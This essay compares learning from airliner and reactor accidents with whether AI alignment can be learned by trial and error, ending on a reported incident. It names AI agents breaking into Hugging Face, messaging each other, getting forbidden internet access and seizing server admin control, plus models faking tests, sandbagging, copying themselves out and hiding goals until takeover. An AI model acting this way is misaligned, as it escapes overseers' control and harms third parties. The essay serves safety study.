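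Building each backup differently helps, but less than one might hope. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, presumably because different programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult.

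Testing is unlikely to reveal such a connection when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If three of them were independent, two would fail together about three times in ten billion hours. If a shared mistake instead made this happen once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would have only about an 8 per cent chance of revealing even one joint failure. Engineers who saw none and assumed independence would believe the system was over 300 times more reliable than it was.

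The FAA warns that independence "may not exist in the practical sense", and expects manufacturers to look for shared causes such as fire, leaking fluids and maintenance errors. It also says that calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic failure is sufficiently unlikely. It does not consider it feasible to quantify pilots' errors for certification. That position is hard to reconcile with its assumption that 99 in 100 MAX crews would cope with MCAS.

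### Downer's answer

Tests and calculations therefore can't establish that a new airliner will be as reliable as the FAA requires. Yet most modern airliners have turned out to be about that reliable. Downer argues that this is because regulators mainly predict a new aircraft's reliability from how often earlier ones have failed in service. They ask what the manufacturer has changed, satisfy themselves that the changes do no harm, and expect the rest to perform as before.

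This requires a lot of service experience. Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft, some for 20 hours a day, so the fleet eventually encounters conditions no one thought to test. This experience matters more as aircraft improve. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer describes a "march of nines", in which engineers have to understand events ten times rarer to move from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent reliability.

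An old aircraft's record is useful only if the new aircraft resembles it, which is why Downer emphasises design stability. Composite materials and fly-by-wire, in which electronic signals replace mechanical links between the pilot and the control surfaces, both promised to save weight and fuel. Airliner manufacturers still waited until air forces had used them for decades, so they benefited from a long test programme whose risks military pilots had taken.

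The third part is repeated correction after failures, which Downer calls "recursive practice", a term he takes from the historian Edward Constant. The lessons are often very specific. Much of what engineers learned from the Aloha accident would be useless for an aircraft built differently, so a manufacturer that changes its designs radically gives up lessons learned from fatal accidents.

An industry can predict accidents without preventing them. With enough flights and a stable design, it could know very accurately that one flight in 10,000 will crash, but that rate would fall only if the industry corrected the causes.

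The FAA's guidance supports much of this account. Manufacturers may cite the service record of comparable systems, and a system that closely resembles an earlier one can need less analysis. Downer says that the FAA presents its approvals as if they came from tests and models of the new aircraft, but the 2024 guidance, at least, is more explicit about the role of experience than this suggests.

### Concorde

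Concorde's manufacturers abandoned the familiar airliner design. It cruised at more than twice the speed of today's airliners, which required a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys and a higher cruising altitude. The wing made it land at such a steep nose-up angle that the nose had to tilt down for the pilots to see the runway. Only 14 Concordes entered service, and they flew passengers from 1976 to 2003.

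Concorde had a perfect record for most of that time. Then in July 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed as it took off from Paris. Harvard Magazine's *When Systems Fracture* describes how an 18-inch strip of titanium on the runway started a chain of failures that killed 113 people.

Downer estimates that Concorde made about 50,000 flights, so in his view one crash made it far less safe than other airliners. The comparison depends on a single accident, but that accident would have been unlikely if Concorde had been as safe as the others. At the American rate of the mid-1990s, one fatal accident per 1.82 million departures, an airliner would have had less than a 3 per cent chance of a fatal crash in 50,000 flights. Even if Concorde made twice as many flights as Downer says, the chance would be only about 5 per cent.

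It is less clear that inexperience caused the crash. Tyres had burst on Concordes before, and in 1979 debris from a burst tyre punctured a fuel tank on an Air France Concorde leaving Washington. Downer also lists Concorde's shared engine housings, which regulations forbid on other airliners, as a contributing factor. Both dangers were at least partly known, and people failed to act on them, just as they failed to act after the DC-10 lost a door over Windsor.

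After the Paris crash, the authorities withdrew Concorde's certificate of airworthiness until engineers had modified it. Engineers learned from the accident, but Concorde flew passengers for only about two more years, and no manufacturer has built a similar airliner to which the lesson could apply. The Soviet equivalent, the Tupolev Tu-144, made only 55 passenger flights and lost two aircraft in its lifetime.

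### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear regulators face a harder version of the problem. If all of the roughly 400 commercial reactors that existed in 2011 had been running since the first nuclear power stations opened in the 1950s, they would have accumulated about 200 million hours. The real total is far lower. Those hours also come from very different machines. Reactors may use pressurised water, boiling water or gas, each type has gone through several generations, and builders adapt individual plants to local earthquake and flood risks.

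After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts in other countries said that their own reactors were too different for them to learn much from the accidents. Downer points out that if a meltdown at a different kind of reactor is irrelevant, so are the years in which reactors of that kind ran safely. A regulator who accepts the experts' argument has to rely on tests and calculations, which can't establish the very low failure rates that reactors require.

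Downer cites historical estimates of one serious meltdown every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years. With 400 reactors, that is one every three to nine years, much more often than official assessments had predicted. But this rate does not make reactors less reliable than airliners per hour of operation. One meltdown in 3,000 reactor-years is one in about 26 million hours, while American airlines in the mid-1990s had a fatal accident about every 3.6 million hours, assuming their flights averaged two hours.

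Downer expects reactors to be less reliable than airliners, because reactor designers have had fewer failures to learn from. The accident figures don't show this, but they better support his other claim, that nobody can predict a reactor's reliability as accurately as an airliner's. This uncertainty matters more for reactors, because one meltdown can force whole towns to evacuate.

He therefore wants governments to study and plan for severe accidents instead of relying on calculations that they won't happen. In 1957, American officials examined the consequences of a major reactor accident, but a 1975 study concluded that such accidents were too unlikely to need much attention. Evacuation plans then concentrated on small leaks, and at the time of Fukushima the American regulator's fallout models extended only 50 miles. Operators kept building several reactors on one site, where an accident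 at one can endanger the others.

### What the nuclear industry did learn

Nuclear operators have learned from accidents too, so the contrast with aviation is not a simple one. In 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made a similar mistake with a similar valve 18 months earlier and avoided serious damage, but, as with TWA 514, the warning had not reached the people who most needed it.

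Within months, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants and share reports of problems. Regulators also required better training and changes to control rooms. These lessons applied to reactors of many designs, since they all depend on valves, alarms and people interpreting instruments under stress. Downer accepts that some lessons carry over, and expects that after Fukushima designers will stop putting all the backup generators underground. In his review of Macrae's book, he suggested that reactor control rooms could make better use of close calls, as aviation does. Ways of working seem to transfer between industries much better than detailed knowledge of a design.

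Reactors do not have to be so varied, either. France built most of its reactors in a few standard series. In late 2021 inspectors found cracks in safety pipes at Civaux, and the operator shut down other reactors of the same design to look for the same fault. That is close to what aviation does. It also shows the drawback of standardisation, because a shared fault can shut down much of a country's electricity supply at once.

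### New technology and false familiarity

New technology has also made flying much safer. Jet engines were far more reliable than the piston engines they replaced. Airbus's accident statistics show fewer loss-of-control accidents per flight among fly-by-wire airliners than among the previous generation. An industry that had refused every unfamiliar idea would have missed these gains. Downer can reply that manufacturers introduced fly-by-wire only after long military use, so this example supports adopting new technology slowly rather than refusing it.

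Composite airliners are harder for Downer's theory to explain. Slayton and Spinardi, whose work he cites, found that many aviation engineers regarded the change to composites as radical. Downer replies that this shows how conservative the engineers are. But if a successful change always counts as modest and a failed one as radical, no accident record could prove him wrong. He needs a way to judge how new a design is before anyone knows how it performs. It may help to judge each component separately, since the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 over its lithium-ion batteries, which were new to airliners, not over its composite structure.

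Familiarity can also mislead a regulator. Boeing won approval for the 737 MAX as a version of an aircraft that had been flying since the 1960s. Most of the design was familiar, but the version of MCAS that brought down two aircraft was new, and the 737's long record provided no evidence of how that system would behave. Downer observes that regulators can require closer scrutiny of new designs than of light modifications, but they can't perfectly define a light modification. Manufacturers have a strong commercial reason to make changes look small.

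For this reason he thinks design stability depends partly on a company's culture, which can decline. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 after take-off, apparently because someone had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. Nobody died, but Downer found the accident worrying because it was so ordinary. A factory had neglected a danger that everybody understood, after decades of refinement had dealt with obscure ones.

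### Six conditions for learning from accidents

Aviation's record and the comparison with reactors suggest that the accident-learning loop needs six conditions.

| Condition | Airliners | Nuclear reactors |
|---|---|---|
| The loss has a limit | A crash usually kills at most a few hundred people | A meltdown can make a large area uninhabitable, though a containment building may hold it |
| Investigators survive | Yes | Yes, in every accident so far |
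| They can read the evidence | Usually, from wreckage and recorders | Often slowly, because radiation keeps people away |
| There are many similar units | Thousands | About 400, of several designs |
| Designs change slowly | Yes, over decades | Many differences between types and sites |
| Someone can order a fix | Yes, through directives and groundings | Yes, but only within each country |

The last four conditions are matters of degree, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Investigators could not recover most of the Comet that crashed near Naples, but they had another Comet to test in a water tank. At Three Mile Island, more than three years passed before engineers got a camera into the damaged core, but before then they knew enough about the valve and the operators' mistake to begin making changes.

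Investigators sometimes have too little evidence to learn from a crash. In 2018 Malaysian investigators reported that they could not determine why Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 had disappeared four years earlier with 239 people aboard. They had no flight recorders and only a few pieces of wreckage, so they couldn't tell manufacturers what to correct. Other flights continued safely enough because whatever happened to Flight 370 did not keep happening to other aircraft.

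Meeting all six conditions does not guarantee that anyone will act. The FAA met them all after Windsor but issued no directive until after the Paris crash.

The first two conditions differ from the others because a failure that violates either one may be unrecoverable, and no number of recorders or similar machines can make up for that. An industry with few similar machines may learn slowly, and one with poor evidence may draw the wrong lesson, but both can try again.

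### When is trial and error acceptable?

Political scientists and philosophers debated these limits in the 1980s, largely because of nuclear power. Aaron Wildavsky gave the best-known defence of trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He objected to "trial without error", his term for the demand that nobody try a new technology until someone has shown it to be safe. He argued that nobody can show this beforehand, so the rule would block almost everything, including inventions that would save lives. A regulator who keeps a vaccine off the market because it will harm a few people may expose many more to the disease.

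Wildavsky preferred many small trials by different people, which he thought would reveal dangers while the damage was still limited. They would also make a society more resilient, meaning better at coping with trouble no one had foreseen. He contrasted resilience with anticipation, the attempt to predict and prevent each particular disaster. Airliners fit his argument well, because a regulator that insisted on proof against every unknown fault could never have approved the Comet or any later jet airliner.

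Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, set out the main objection to relying on trial and error in *No Moral Nukes* (1980). He argued that it is appropriate only if people have good reason to expect the errors to be small, and can recognise and correct them quickly. He thought nuclear power met neither condition, because a reactor that can have a small accident can also have a large one, and illness from leaking radiation may not appear until years after anyone could have prevented it.

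Wildavsky discussed Goodin's objection, but his central point, that excessive caution also kills people, only partly answers it. If a regulator delays a useful technology, people go without its benefits and some may die as a result, but the regulator can still discover the mistake and approve the technology later. A large enough accident leaves no such chance to recover. Small trials also help only if the damage they can do is small. An airline can try a new aircraft on one route and risk only the people on board and those below, but testing one full-sized reactor exposes everyone nearby to the full danger.

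Goodin's test is hard to apply strictly, though, because people have to judge the size of an error before it happens. The number of seats on an airliner gives a rough limit, but the size of a reactor accident depends largely on whether the containment holds, and predictions about that may be wrong.

In *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse asked why several technologies expected to cause disasters in the United States had not done so. They concluded that regulators had gradually developed a more careful kind of trial and error. Regulators first took precautions against the worst outcome they could imagine, then tested the danger, watched what happened, and tightened or relaxed the precautions as they learned.

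Early reactors relied on remote sites and strong containment buildings to limit the harm from an accident. As reactors grew larger in the 1960s, officials could no longer be sure that the building would survive a meltdown, so they put more effort into preventing one. Three Mile Island is good evidence for keeping both defences. Prevention failed there, but the containment held and little radiation escaped, so the utilities could learn from the accident. Chernobyl had no comparable containment building, and its 1986 accident contaminated large parts of Ukraine and Belarus.

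Chemical regulation was cruder. For decades companies sold pesticides and other products first, and regulators responded once damage appeared. In 1976 Congress required manufacturers to notify the Environmental Protection Agency before making a new chemical, so that officials could ask for tests. Waiting for damage works worst when harm takes decades to appear. Industry had used chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, for more than 40 years before chemists warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. By then the gases had spread through the atmosphere, and no one could recall them the way a faulty aircraft part can be recalled.

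Gene splicing is the clearest example of Morone and Woodhouse's strategy. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating a dangerous microbe. Two years later the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, prohibited the most worrying experiments and required secure laboratories for many others. For some work, scientists had to use weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. They also ran experiments to test whether the dangers were real. The results were reassuring, and the institutes relaxed the rules within a few years.

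The absence of a disaster doesn't prove that these precautions prevented one, since the experiments may never have been very dangerous. But the precautions were only a modest burden, and officials could reverse them when the evidence improved. They could also test the weakened bacteria before anyone relied on them for riskier work. Without such a safe trial, the first barrier has to work the first time something goes badly wrong.

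## Whether trial and error can work when an AI failure may be unrecoverable

The biologists who paused their gene-splicing experiments in 1974 could later test their weakened bacteria before relying on them. Some AI researchers think developers of very capable AI won't be able to test their safeguards this way, because the most important safeguards are those meant to contain a system that could defeat them. These researchers worry mainly about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. They expect alignment to become critical with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

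### The argument that the first critical attempt must succeed

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called trial and error "unworkable" for existential risks, which he defined as those that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". People have learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters such as Chernobyl because these have happened many times, and enough people survived each one to do better afterwards. The same is true of airliner crashes. For existential risks, Bostrom argued that people would have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it.

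In a footnote he allowed that milder versions of a disaster can sometimes help. Small meteor impacts, for example, let astronomers estimate the chance of one big enough to destroy our species. But he thought most serious existential risks had no such precedent. Much of the later argument about AI is over whether the failures of today's systems can provide similar evidence about an unrecoverable one.

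In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system so capable that it would kill everyone if it were misaligned. He thought alignment was possible, and expected that researchers with a hundred years and unlimited retries would work out which ideas were sound. He did not require perfection, and would have accepted a powerful system with a slightly less than even chance of killing over a billion people.

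But he expected people to have neither the time nor the chance to keep retrying. Suitable chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so he guessed that five more groups would be able to destroy the world within two years of the first group gaining that ability. The following year, he wrote in the Time article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that after a first failure with superhuman AI "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead".

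Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, developed the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide the future into a time before and a time after AI becomes able to kill everyone. Adler's review of the book quotes their description of the gap between the two. People can still overpower an AI system and change its goals before the gap, but after it the system must never try to kill them, because it would succeed. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but need them to work after it.

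The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone will eventually build an AI system that could kill everyone, or take control permanently, if it tried.
2. If such a system is misaligned it will probably try, and then nobody will be able to correct the mistake.
3. Developers can therefore test their alignment methods only on systems that could not succeed.
4. Methods that work on those systems may fail on one that could.
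5. So the methods have to work the first time they are really needed.

Most critics accept that nobody can safely test a defence against takeover on a system able to take over, because a failed test would be the disaster itself. They disagree mainly about how likely methods developed on weaker systems are to fail on one that could take over. The lack of a safe test means only that the methods must work the first time, and engineers do sometimes manage that. To justify the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares also have to show that the methods will almost certainly fail.

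### Extinction and loss of control

A failure can be unrecoverable because nobody survives it. Bostrom imagined a superintelligent system that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The harm would come from a badly specified goal and enough power to pursue it, not from malice.

People could survive but lose control for good, which Bostrom's definition also covers. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, considers this a serious possibility even though he rejects much of Yudkowsky's reasoning. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he wrote that an AI catastrophe could well look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity to resist.

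Control could also pass to AI more gradually. If companies and governments come to rely on AI systems for most of their work, they may find them very hard to switch off, even after a serious failure. An aviation regulator can ground one type of airliner because passengers can use others. Switching off AI systems would be much harder if they ran the power grid, the banks and the regulator's own operations.

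It is far from settled whether any of this will happen. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, called the book's central thesis unproven because it is not known how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* accepts that a superintelligence with long-term goals and no particular wish for people to live happily could probably kill them, but its reviewer complained that the book does not properly defend the assumptions it adds later. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* points out that the basic story dates mostly from 2005 to 2008, before anyone had built the kind of AI now in use.

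Bostrom argued that people facing this kind of uncertainty have to act on their best current estimate, even if the danger later proves imaginary. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but they could not find that out by trial and error. They had to rely on calculation, which worked because nuclear physics was already good enough to answer the question. Alignment researchers have no theory that would let them do the same for a superintelligence.

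### Why spacecraft are the usual comparison

Yudkowsky and Soares draw their engineering comparisons mainly from spacecraft and nuclear reactors rather than airliners. In an online supplement to their book, quoted in the discussion below a review by Boaz Barak, they use the example of space probe designers to answer the complaint that their argument is unscientific. A probe has to work in conditions engineers can't fully reproduce on the ground, and they can't bring it back for repairs. Engineers have sometimes succeeded on the first attempt, but they had robust tools and theories that made accurate predictions, and Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers have neither.

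The comparison with space probes captures the difficulty of testing but understates what is at stake. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team had used imperial units and another metric. It investigated, and its next orbiter reached Mars two years later. Spacecraft engineers can recover from losing a probe, and they have learned from many such losses. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, AI developers face the same difficulty of testing but would not get another attempt after a failure.

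In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, objects that the book describes accidents with reactors and spacecraft but leaves out the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that came back. He concedes that the omission would make sense if a single failure ended everything, but he doubts that AI has a threshold beyond which that is true.

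### A model of repeated failures

A simple model helps to show what the two sides disagree about. It is the author's own and does not come from either side. Suppose that each serious AI failure has the same probability *q* of being unrecoverable, and that one failure doesn't affect the next. The chance that people are still in a position to correct things after *N* serious failures is:

*Chance of survival* = (1 − *q*)^*N*

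For example, if *q* is 5 per cent, the chance of surviving 20 failures is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent.

| *q* | Survival after 20 failures | Survival after 50 failures | Failures before survival falls below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 8% | 14 |
| 1% | 82% | 61% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 95% | 693 |

For airliner crashes *q* is zero, so aviation could have hundreds of fatal accidents without any risk of losing the ability to learn from them. For AI, even a small *q* matters if developers need to learn from many failures. Aviation's method would be far too dangerous at a *q* of 5 per cent, but at 0.1 per cent, learning from a few dozen failures might be acceptable, depending on how valuable the technology was.

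Nobody can measure *q* by counting past failures, because anyone still able to study the record will find that every failure so far was recoverable, whether *q* is large or small. Such a record is only weak evidence that *q* is small. Surviving 20 failures would be less than three times as likely if *q* were 0.1 per cent as if it were 5 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that *q* was below 0.1 per cent, people would need to survive about 3,000 serious failures in a row. Aircraft engineers have the same problem with the billion-hour target, but a fleet of airliners can keep accumulating hours.

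The model's most doubtful assumption is that *q* stays the same. If people learn from each failure, *q* should fall. Suppose it starts at 5 per cent and halves after every failure. The chance of surviving all the failures then stays above about 90 per cent, however many there are, and most of the danger comes from the first few.

But AI systems are also becoming more capable, which could push *q* up. Suppose *q* starts at 0.1 per cent and doubles with each failure. The chance of surviving seven failures is 88 per cent, but the chance of surviving ten is only 28 per cent. Someone looking back on the good record after the seventh failure could easily conclude that the method was working.

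Yudkowsky and Soares think *q* jumps from almost zero for every failure before the gap to close to one for the first failure after it. If so, the number of early failures people survive hardly matters unless those failures teach them how to prevent the later one. Their opponents expect *q* to rise more slowly, or expect people to learn fast enough to keep it low. The dispute depends on how large *q* will be, how many lessons developers need, and whether small failures teach them about large ones. Most of the published argument is about the lessons.

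### What weaker systems can teach

Christiano accused Yudkowsky of blurring two claims. He agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it. Researchers can build and study small models of alignment failures. They can also work on interpretability, which means finding out how a model's internal workings produce its answers, and where they already know of standards they can't yet meet. Christiano thought this was enough for something like ordinary research and development.

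Yudkowsky did write that developers can gather all sorts of information from systems too weak to kill anyone. He and Christiano disagree about how much of it will still hold for later systems. Yudkowsky expected many alignment problems to appear only once a system was already dangerous. He also called the change from lower to higher intelligence drastic, and said it would give a system new options and could bring back problems that developers thought they had fixed. Christiano replied that no foreseeable way of building AI requires a single large jump. In his view, developers keep training their systems as capability gradually increases, so each system faces conditions only slightly different from those the last one faced.

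He also expected AI to be useful for alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous. He argued that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research in general, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. Researchers would then learn more from the same number of failures, though he admitted this would not eliminate the problem.

People usually solve technical problems because their failures force them to. In his reply, Christiano conceded that this might not happen with alignment. He expected companies to be able to build valuable AI products without solving it, so nothing would force them to solve it until too late. He thought this made the scientific problem only a little harder but the institutional problem "vastly harder". The FAA's handling of the DC-10 after Windsor supports him, because the aircraft had landed safely and there was too little pressure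 on anyone to order the known remedy.

AI developers have made a case for gradual release that closely resembles Wildavsky's case for many small trials. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that a series of increasingly capable releases gives people and governments time to adapt and lets the company learn from each one. Working in secret and releasing something very powerful all at once would leave no time for correction. OpenAI has a commercial interest in releasing products, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives.

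Barak gives the fullest version of this argument. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares see everything in binary terms, while the evidence so far shows continuous, if exponential, growth. AI systems overtake people at different skills at different times, so he doubts there will be one moment when AI becomes superhuman. Each improvement also helps the people who use AI to defend themselves and to study AI. He expects increasingly large accidents and harmful outcomes long before any system can kill everyone, so he thinks there will be "more than one chance to get it right".

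### Does gradual progress close the gap?

In the discussion of Barak's review, one participant replied that the gap is between failures people can learn from and failures that kill the observer. Even if capability rises smoothly from one to the other, lessons from the first kind still have to hold for the second. Another participant answered that a difference in conditions need not matter. They argued that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and that it takes more than an abstract argument to show that alignment is less likely to work under new conditions.

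Yudkowsky and Soares' supplement tries to explain the relevant difference with an analogy. Suppose you are thinking of making your colleague Bob dictator of your country, and you first test him as mock dictator of your town. Bob knows the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out. His good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with a real army, because abusing his power is likely to work only once he has one.

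Barak accepted the comparison but argued that developers will not promote one Bob straight from a mock town to a whole country. They will employ many generations of Bobs, first on short coding tasks, then as junior and senior staff, and perhaps eventually as mayor of a real town. For this testing to fail, every Bob would have to seem perfectly helpful at every stage, never revealing his intentions while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak thought this very unlikely, though not impossible. If things did go wrong, he expected that people would have missed many chances to prevent it.

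Mass use could expose a misaligned system, just as flying a large fleet of airliners exposes rare faults. Suppose the system reveals its misalignment once in every 1,000 tasks, and its developers notice half of these slips. Over 10,000 tasks they should catch it about five times, and the chance that they never catch it is under 1 per cent. But a more capable system may slip less often. At one slip in every million tasks, the chance that they never catch it over 10,000 tasks is more than 99 per cent.

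People can also notice a failure without correcting its cause. Barak conceded that they might explain the failures away. Airlines, too, failed to improve after near misses that showed no clear sign of danger. An AI system that deletes some files or lies about its work may look like a product with bugs. Developers could train away each symptom and believe they were making progress while the underlying cause remained.

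*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a post that reviews Yudkowsky's claims one by one, argues that the techniques used on OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, only had to last until the next model, when developers could revise them, and never had to work on GPT-5.4. The sharp jump in capability that Yudkowsky expected had not happened, even though developers were already using AI heavily in their own research. Each year without such a jump allows another year of useful alignment work, some of it done by AI.

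This is a good answer to anyone who thinks alignment methods must survive one enormous leap, but the risks also add up over many small steps. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of an unnoticed failure, the chance of getting through 20 steps without one is 82 per cent. People can still correct early failures when they come to light, so failures in the last few steps matter much more, and nobody knows in advance which steps those are.

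One commenter on the 2026 post argued that danger can rise suddenly even when capability rises steadily. If capability starts at minus 50 and rises one point a month, and a system can do serious harm only above zero, then the danger stays flat for 50 months and every safety method seems to work. After that the danger starts to climb, though capability is still rising at the same rate. In the commenter's example, one release seems fine, and the next, only slightly more capable, fakes its test results, tampers with the training of its successors and copies itself out of the company's computers.

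The cracks in Aloha's 737 also did no obvious harm until they joined up, but after the accident engineers could inspect every other old 737. In the example, the commenter assumes that nobody could examine the first failure.

Participants also disagreed about how much AI was helping. One cited two published results in automated safety research and thought them stronger than anything published in automated research on making AI more capable. Safety experiments often need less computing power, so an automated researcher can run more of them for the same money. Another participant replied that these results were not central examples of what aligning a superintelligence would require. AI learns fastest at tasks whose answers are easy to check, and the hardest parts of alignment are not like that. If the sceptic is right, the help Christiano expected may come first on the easier problems.

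### When good behaviour may be misleading

An aircraft does not try to pass its tests. De Havilland's engineers were misled by their test section, but it would have cracked at the same point whether or not anyone was watching. A capable AI system might be able to tell a test from real use. If it had goals its developers would reject, it would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to defeat them. A long record of good behaviour is the best evidence that an airliner is safe, but a dangerous AI system that was waiting could produce the same record as a safe one.

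AI models can already tell, to some extent, when they are being tested. For the 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues showed leading models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

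That September, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, reported an attempt to train this kind of behaviour away. In their tests, covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model's reasoning also included more statements that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made it behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, written by a large panel of experts for governments, found that models had begun to distinguish tests from real use more often.

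These findings make good test results weaker evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere, but they don't show that any model is hiding a plan. A model can learn what a test looks like simply because tests look artificial. One participant in the 2026 discussion argued that Anthropic's checks for misalignment depend heavily on its models being unable to hide it, and that Anthropic could rely on this less as the models improved.

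Christiano thought researchers could study deception of this kind before it became dangerous. He also doubted that a system could hide how capable it was throughout its development. Training rewards impressive results, so it should weed out any system that holds back. This is a good reason to expect developers to know roughly what their systems can do. It gives less assurance about the systems' goals, because a system could do impressive work while waiting for a chance to act on different ones.

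Barak found the idea of waiting implausible for a different reason. To stay hidden, a system would have to care about taking over more than anything it could gain now, and be content to let a later generation do it. He expects any tendency towards covert action to change gradually between generations, so researchers would see it grow. Another participant asked him to suppose that the generations were perfectly allied, so that an early system would be glad to wait for its successors. A weak system might also gamble on a poor chance of success because it expected a stronger rival to replace it, and the attempt would warn people.

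A more detailed objection in the same discussion is that researchers may be able to study only the less capable deceptive systems. Suppose deceptive systems above a certain level of capability can reliably avoid detection, and takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers can then catch and study only systems below the first level, but their methods have to work on systems all the way up to the second. The systems they catch may also be unrepresentative, because they are the ones that were bad at hiding. The commenter still thought researchers would probably be able to study deception in advance, but warned that it could easily go badly, especially if AI research sped up and left them little time.

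Critics complain that bad behaviour is taken to confirm a theory of this kind, while good behaviour doesn't count against it. A passage quoted in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* says that Yudkowsky and Soares present no theory that data could falsify. The post replies that a system may not try to escape until it knows it can succeed. That may be true, but it only restates the problem, and people who hold this view should still explain what evidence would reassure them.

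One participant in the exchange with Barak proposed two tests, and wrote that passing either would be strong evidence but would not settle the matter. Developers could show that today's models almost never lie in their reasoning, delete people's code or give help they should refuse. Or researchers could fully explain how GPT-2 Small works, a tiny model by current standards. Another commenter warned against the first test, because a developer who concentrates on pushing failure rates to zero will treat every drop as progress. The interpretability test avoids this weakness. It requires something closer to what physicists had in 1945, an understanding good enough to predict what will happen in conditions that nobody has tried.

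### Slow adoption and resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because organisations had to change too. They expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and they expect that a system will have to prove reliable in less important jobs before anyone gives it control of something important. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem for developers to work on throughout a system's life, and don't expect it to defeat every attempt at detection.

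They therefore recommend resilience, as Wildavsky did. Better computer security helps whether the cause of trouble is a misaligned system, a criminal or an ordinary bug, and so do limits on what any one AI system is allowed to do. Similarly, vents in the DC-10's floor would have helped no matter how the door had failed.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, *q* stays low for a long time and people have years to act on each lesson. Their evidence applies better to hospitals and banks than to AI developers, which can use a new model in their own research the day it finishes training, without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. Christiano, who also expects gradual progress, thought AI might go from being involved only in research to controlling everything in less than a year. Resilience can lower the chance that a failure becomes unrecoverable, but it doesn't help once one has.

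One can think trial and error is a poor method here without sharing Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster. In *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a defender of the book argued that it is hard to be more than 90 per cent confident that everything will go well, which leaves at least a 10 per cent chance that a race to superintelligence ends in ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill answered that he had been criticising the argument Yudkowsky and Soares actually made, which was not for 10 per cent.

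He was right about the book. But a one-in-ten chance of ruin fails Goodin's test that errors be small and correctable, just as a nine-in-ten chance does. The lower figure does affect the choice of remedy. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers have solved alignment. MacAskill thinks that comes closer to relying on a single safeguard, and would rather pursue many at once.

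## How far AI incidents are investigated and corrected today

People who expect developers to learn from AI's smaller failures assume that somebody will notice those failures, find the cause and correct it. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could attack software, about 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Agents are systems that use software tools to work through a task on their own, and no human had told these ones to break in. The failure was serious but recoverable, because people could still investigate it and correct the cause.

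OpenAI noticed the incident late, but it kept most of the evidence and let outsiders examine some of it. The later stages of the accident-learning loop were much weaker, because OpenAI chose its own remedies and decided itself when to resume work, and no regulator checked whether the remedies worked.

### Detection

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without open access to the internet. In late May an internal team saw one agent exchanging messages with others, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's August technical report, a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June. On-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July, after agents overloaded an internal server, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July. The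 main break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July.

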